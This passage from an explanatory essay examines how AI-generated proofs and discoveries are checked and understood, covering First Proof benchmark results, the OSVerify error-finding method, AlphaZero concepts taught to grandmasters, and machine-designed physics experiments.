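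Together, the systems solved all ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports a cost of $36 for GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, which used Astra along with other models. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra but cost about 50 times as much, and the organisers worry that mathematicians without access to that much computing power could fall behind. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions also had negative average scores for exposition.

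First Proof says ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this seems to count the problem it could not answer in June. More importantly, the third batch had new problems, longer human proofs and a penalty for errors, so the difference in scores does not measure how much the systems improved.

Both batches were also easier to grade than a real backlog would be, because the organisers already had a correct solution to every problem and referees could compare each submission with it. Nobody has such a solution when an AI system claims to have settled an open question. Quicker forms of grading also depend on known answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of another system on the third batch, in which a language model compared the system's results with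 the published answers. This was a quick way to check the system's conclusions, but it did not review the proofs.

### Machines as referees

Language models share many of one another's mistakes, so a model's approval of a proof is weak evidence that the proof is right. A specific objection is more useful, because a person can check it without relying on the model that raised it. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify to produce such objections. It works in four steps:

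1. A model divides the proof into two parts and usually divides each part in two again.
2. It looks for mistakes in the whole proof and in each part, with the complete proof always available.
3. A second stage judges each suspected mistake 16 times, deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
4. OSVerify finds the suspected mistake with the largest share of "serious" verdicts, and rejects the proof if that share reaches a chosen threshold.

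For example, suppose the model suspects three mistakes, and they receive 1, 4 and 14 serious verdicts out of 16. The largest share is 14/16, or about 0.88, so OSVerify would reject the proof at a threshold of 0.8 and pass it at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more wrong proofs but also rejects more correct ones.

The design relies on the idea that confirming a suspected mistake is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this on First Proof solutions. They measured how often a model's scores correctly identified the worse of two items, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model achieved 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific suspected mistakes.

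Nie and colleagues then tested the full method, OSVerify, on 59 wrong and 35 correct First Proof solutions. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for a model to solve reliably. With at most 5% of correct solutions rejected, asking one of these models 16 times whether the whole proof was right caught 36% of the wrong ones. OSVerify caught 58% with the same model, and 62% after they trained the model that judges suspected mistakes. On problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the trained version caught 90%.

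The figures for research problems come from a small test with 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allows OSVerify to reject only one of them. Nie and colleagues also reported the threshold that worked best on the solutions being tested, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse on new ones.

Even taken at face value, these rates are lower than the 80% in the backlog example. If a filter catches 58% of the 500 false claims, 210 of them remain along with 475 true ones, so experts have to read 685 claims a month. The backlog then grows by 85 a month instead of 400. Stronger models may filter better, but they may also write wrong proofs that are harder to catch.

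Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. In every preprint, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision.

This is a good result for a referee, whose job includes getting authors to correct their papers. But a filter that threw out every paper with a genuine mistake would have discarded 11 papers whose main conclusions were right, so the third step, which separates serious mistakes from minor ones, matters as much as the search. The 11 papers are a small and unusual selection from OpenAI's output, so they do not show what share of its papers contain mistakes. Judging how much time OSVerify saves would also require knowing how many false alarms experts had to read.

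In another case, three mathematicians used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by other AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft. Liu, who worked on both the proof and OSVerify, reports that OSVerify then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. He describes a similar case in which OSVerify found a major error in a manuscript and the author used GPT-6 Pro to repair it. Three more AI reviews found no problems, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof.

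These examples show that a dozen clean reviews from AI systems can all be wrong, but they cannot show how often OSVerify misses a mistake, because its developers chose them. When OSVerify passed proofs of three open statements in the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other parts of mathematics, human experts examined the proofs before anyone treated the statements as settled.

### Where the remaining work moves

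Automation speeds up some kinds of evaluation far more than others:

| Task | What limits its speed | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Computing power | Decide whether the statement means what its authors say |
| Refereeing an ordinary proof | Specialists' time | Judge objections and look for errors that machines missed |
| Making and measuring a compound | Equipment, ingredients and reaction times | Decide what the product is and whether it is new |
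| Testing a drug | Patients, and the time a disease takes to change | Choose which drugs to test and which outcomes matter |
| Judging importance | The attention of people who know the field | Nearly all of it |

Formal proofs come closest to removing the bottleneck, because a program can check even the Riemann proof in minutes, and a second computer can check another proof at the same time. Writing formal proofs used to be the slow part. *Beyond Correctness* cites notes in which Terence Tao observed that the work took too much human labour for mathematicians to formalise a significant share of new papers as they appeared. AI systems can now do much of that writing.

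The work then shifts to confirming that each formal statement means what it is claimed to mean, which took up much of the Yang–Mills committee's time. This step can get faster over time, because mathematicians can reuse a definition once they have checked it, as Alpöge did. Libraries of trusted definitions in more subjects would therefore save referees time on future theorems.

Chemists cannot check a predicted material by running a second computer for a few dollars. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 attempts in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt the 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable, and 100 laboratories would need about three years. People would still have to identify what the robots had made, which was the hard part in the A-Lab dispute.

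Clinical trials are harder still to speed up. More computing power could not have shortened the 12-week rentosertib trial, but better predictions can help doctors choose which drugs to test. If there are enough patients for 20 trials a year and one in ten of the drugs tested works, the trials will yield an average of two useful drugs a year, whether AI systems propose 1,000 candidates or 100,000. If better screening raises the share that work to three in ten, the same 20 trials will yield an average of six.

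Nobody yet has a good way to automate judgements of importance. Abouzaid and colleagues restricted First Proof to proving given statements partly because they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A community can still decide what to read first. Heidari and Mohseni, for instance, propose starting with findings that many others depend on. In the backlog example, 950 true claims arrive each month and experts can read 600, so someone has to choose which to read even if every false claim has been removed.

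## Whether people can learn the concepts behind machine results

Experts studying a machine-generated result may lack a concept they need to understand it. How much this matters depends on whether they can learn the concept. A result that baffles every specialist today could be in textbooks in ten years, or it could stay beyond human concepts for good. So far, people who have tried to learn from machines in chess, physics and mathematics have often succeeded, at least in part.

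### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct test used the chess program AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues searched for ideas that the program used but people did not, without deciding in advance what to look for. They defined a concept as a teachable unit of knowledge that helps the learner with a task. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron in a layer of AlphaZero's neural network, with as many zeros as possible.

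To find these lists, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had explored. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activity (3, 1) after a move in the chosen line and (1, 2) after the corresponding move in a weaker line. Multiplying each pair by the list (1, 0), number by number, and adding the results gives 3 for the chosen line and 1 for the weaker one, so the chosen line correctly scores higher. The list (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, which is the wrong order. A list that scores the chosen line higher at move after move may represent what led AlphaZero to choose that line.

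The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether this helped more than training on random positions.
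- **Novelty:** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than two in every hundred.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts without being told what they were. For each concept, they attempted four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted four new puzzles.

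Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 afterwards. Each improved by one to five puzzles. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three.

Luck is not a very likely explanation. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen only about 5% of the time. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. A larger study could show half the players examples of the concept and the other half equally surprising moves that illustrate something else, then give everyone the same puzzles. The researchers made a similar comparison when they taught networks.

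The study also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had selected concepts for being teachable. Many of the candidates they discarded represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the discarded candidates were not all too hard for people to learn.

One of the concepts shows how a machine can combine familiar ideas into a new one. In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn near the king. White then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this one had not thought of combining them here. The grandmaster solved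 none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. AlphaZero never learned the rules that human players learn, such as bringing the king to safety early, and departs from them more readily. The researchers could not say exactly what all the puzzles for a concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned something from examples that nobody could yet put into words.

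### Learning from computer-designed experiments

Physicists have turned a machine's design into a principle they can state. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) described a new way to entangle photons, which means linking them so that their measurement results are correlated even though no photon has a definite value of its own. The physicists found the method by analysing the output of a program that designs quantum experiments.

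The method uses crystals that occasionally turn laser light into a pair of photons. One version has four crystals and four detectors:

| Crystal | Where its two photons go | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detectors A and C | Horizontal |
| 2 | Detectors B and D | Horizontal |
| 3 | Detectors A and B | Vertical |
| 4 | Detectors C and D | Vertical |

Suppose two crystals produce pairs at the same time and every detector receives one photon. The pairs must have come from crystals 1 and 2 or from crystals 3 and 4, because any other combination leaves a detector empty. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, send two photons to A and none to D. If nothing reveals which two crystals produced the pairs, the photons are in a superposition, a quantum combination of "all horizontal" and "all vertical". They are therefore entangled, although no crystal produced an entangled pair.

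Once the physicists saw this, they could extend the method without simulating each new experiment, which is the ability de Regt's criterion requires. Adding crystals gives more entangled photons, and other properties of light can replace polarisation. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) describes a laboratory version.

As with the queen sacrifice, the machine had found a new use for something people already knew. Physicists had used the method's main ingredient in 1991, when they overlapped the paths of photons from two crystals so that nobody could tell which crystal had produced them. Krenn and colleagues also realised that a common source of entangled photons was a special case of their method.

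The gravitational-wave detectors have been harder to understand. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, gave a program a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with hundreds of adjustable settings. A mirror that lets all the light through works like no mirror at all, so the program could change a detector's layout by changing only the settings. It found 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulation than LIGO Voyager, a planned detector, even after the team tuned Voyager for the same signals. Another routine simplified the designs by removing parts that had no effect.

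The team could then explain important features of several of the best designs. The existing LIGO detectors use a beam splitter to send light from one laser into two long arms. Most of the new designs the team examined have a laser for each arm, and the light from both arms meets at a beam splitter with two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the two outputs, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign at both. Closing one output with a mirror therefore makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other output.

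Krenn and Champion report that half a year of analysis failed to explain why the designs worked. This seems to conflict with the previous account, but both can be true, because physicists may understand one feature of a detector, or a few detectors out of 50, without understanding the rest.

### Whether the machine has to understand

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* describes three ways a machine can help people understand something. As a computational microscope, it simulates what nobody can observe, such as how the sugars on the coronavirus's spike protein behave as the protein opens and closes. As a source of inspiration, it suggests something surprising that people then explain, as the program did with entangled photons. As an agent of understanding, it would itself find the general principle and be able to teach it.

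The article proposes a test for whether a machine is an agent of understanding. The machine teaches a scientific theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the machine and the student separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations across a range of non-trivial questions, the machine counts as understanding the theory.

A teacher and student who share a mistake could pass this test, because the article leaves aside whether the explanation is true. A system might also understand something but fail because it teaches it badly, much as William Thurston understood foliations better than his papers conveyed. Krenn and Champion concede that the test cannot be used on a large scale if people must judge each case.

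*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) points out that it is unclear whether a machine has to understand something to give people a new understanding of it. The entanglement case suggests that it does not, since the program only produced designs and people worked out the principle. A machine that did understand might still save people the weeks it usually takes to understand such a design.

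### How far people have explained the 2026 proofs

Mathematicians quickly explained some of the year's AI results. In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) reports that the model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems had not usually used. The mathematician Will Sawin has since found a better proof.

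In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* notes that researchers published simpler proofs within days.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's proof of it, which Radziwiłł reduced to half a page, also contained many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that people had "toyed with" much of it but had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put it together.

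The Navier–Stokes proof was harder to learn from. In September, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reported that several mathematicians found OpenAI's 166-page paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper did not show which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas connected, but he thought it could still advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, called it terribly written. He admitted that his own rushed paper was not well written either, but said its introduction contained the key ideas.

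In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result on the same problem, according to Understanding AI. This is only weak evidence that people learned from OpenAI's paper, because the pair already had their own approach and had been using AI.

The Riemann proof may contain more new mathematics. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory rather than existing technique. By early December, mathematicians had outlined the argument but still lacked readable proofs of some intermediate results.

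In March, Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The link to elliptic curves that Michael Rubinstein traced in the proof could be such a connection. If so, the proof would join existing subjects in a way that nobody had tried, as the unit-distance result did on a much smaller scale.

Besides solving old problems, a machine could contribute a concept by proposing a new conjecture. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the Birch Test, named after the mathematician Bryan Birch, to judge such discoveries. To pass, an AI system must make the discovery without human steering, people must be able to state it as a precise conjecture, and it must be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He knows of no major conjecture that has passed. A pattern called murmurations,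 which he and three colleagues found with the help of machine learning, came close. In this pattern, certain averages taken over many elliptic curves rise and fall in waves that look like a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the test because people guided the discovery.

### Bad writing or new concepts

A proof can be hard to follow because it is badly written or because it relies on an idea that readers do not have. People have quickly simplified several of the 2026 proofs, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from bad writing. Length alone is poor evidence for either explanation. For example, Luke Sernau and colleagues produced a much shorter Lean version of the Riemann proof, which showed that most of the original lines were unnecessary but did not show whether the rest contained a new concept.

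An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly give mathematicians one of three texts: the original proof, an expert's rewrite that adds no new concepts, or the same rewrite with worked examples of the idea they suspect is new. Everyone would then answer the same questions about a related problem that none of the texts discusses. The results might look like one of these invented cases:

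| Text | Correct answers if bad writing is the problem | Correct answers if readers lack a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 20% | 20% |
| Rewrite | 70% | 30% |
| Rewrite with examples of the new idea | 75% | 70% |

The readers should come from several fields, because a concept can be new in one field and routine in another. For example, a specialist in Erdős's problems might have struggled with the unit-distance proof, while an algebraic number theorist might have found its methods familiar.

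Mathematicians can also track a proof's unfamiliar definitions as people simplify the proof. If a definition disappears from every shorter version, it was never necessary to the proof. If people keep the definition and start using it to prove other theorems, they have probably learned a new concept. Donald Davidson's argument against completely untranslatable conceptual schemes does not rule out people learning new concepts in this way.

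### Explanations that only seem to work

AI systems can write both proofs and explanations, and a reader can ask for an easier example or more detail on one step. Heidari and Mohseni expect people will often still be able to comprehend AI-generated results. They worry more that relying on AI will weaken the other abilities that understanding requires.

A clear explanation can also make people think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argued that scientists who use AI tools may overestimate how deeply they understand a subject. They warned that scientists may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools, or forget that the tools reflect the viewpoints of the people and data behind them.

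Psychologists had already found the first of these illusions in research that did not involve AI. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked.

The chess study contains a possible example. One grandmaster wrote that AlphaZero's plan in a puzzle "seems convincing to me", but when given a new puzzle for the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept. They could draw that conclusion only because they had tested the players on new positions instead of asking whether the lesson made sense.

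Scientists could test AI-written explanations in the same way. Readers would first rate their understanding, then put the AI system away and answer questions about cases it had not discussed. For the entangled photons, a good question is what would happen if the photons from crystals 3 and 4 always arrived noticeably later than those from crystals 1 and 2. The arrival times would reveal which crystals had produced them, so the entanglement would disappear. Someone who had only memorised the explanation might not predict this.

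Researchers could also give some readers an explanation with a false step. If those readers did not notice the mistake and felt as confident as readers given the correct explanation, their confidence would be weak evidence that they understood.

A whole field can have the same illusion if every specialist assumes that somebody else understands the difficult part. For Rubinstein's 15-step outline of the Riemann proof, mathematicians could ask for a named volunteer to answer questions about each step without AI. Any step without a volunteer would need more work, however clear its written account seemed.
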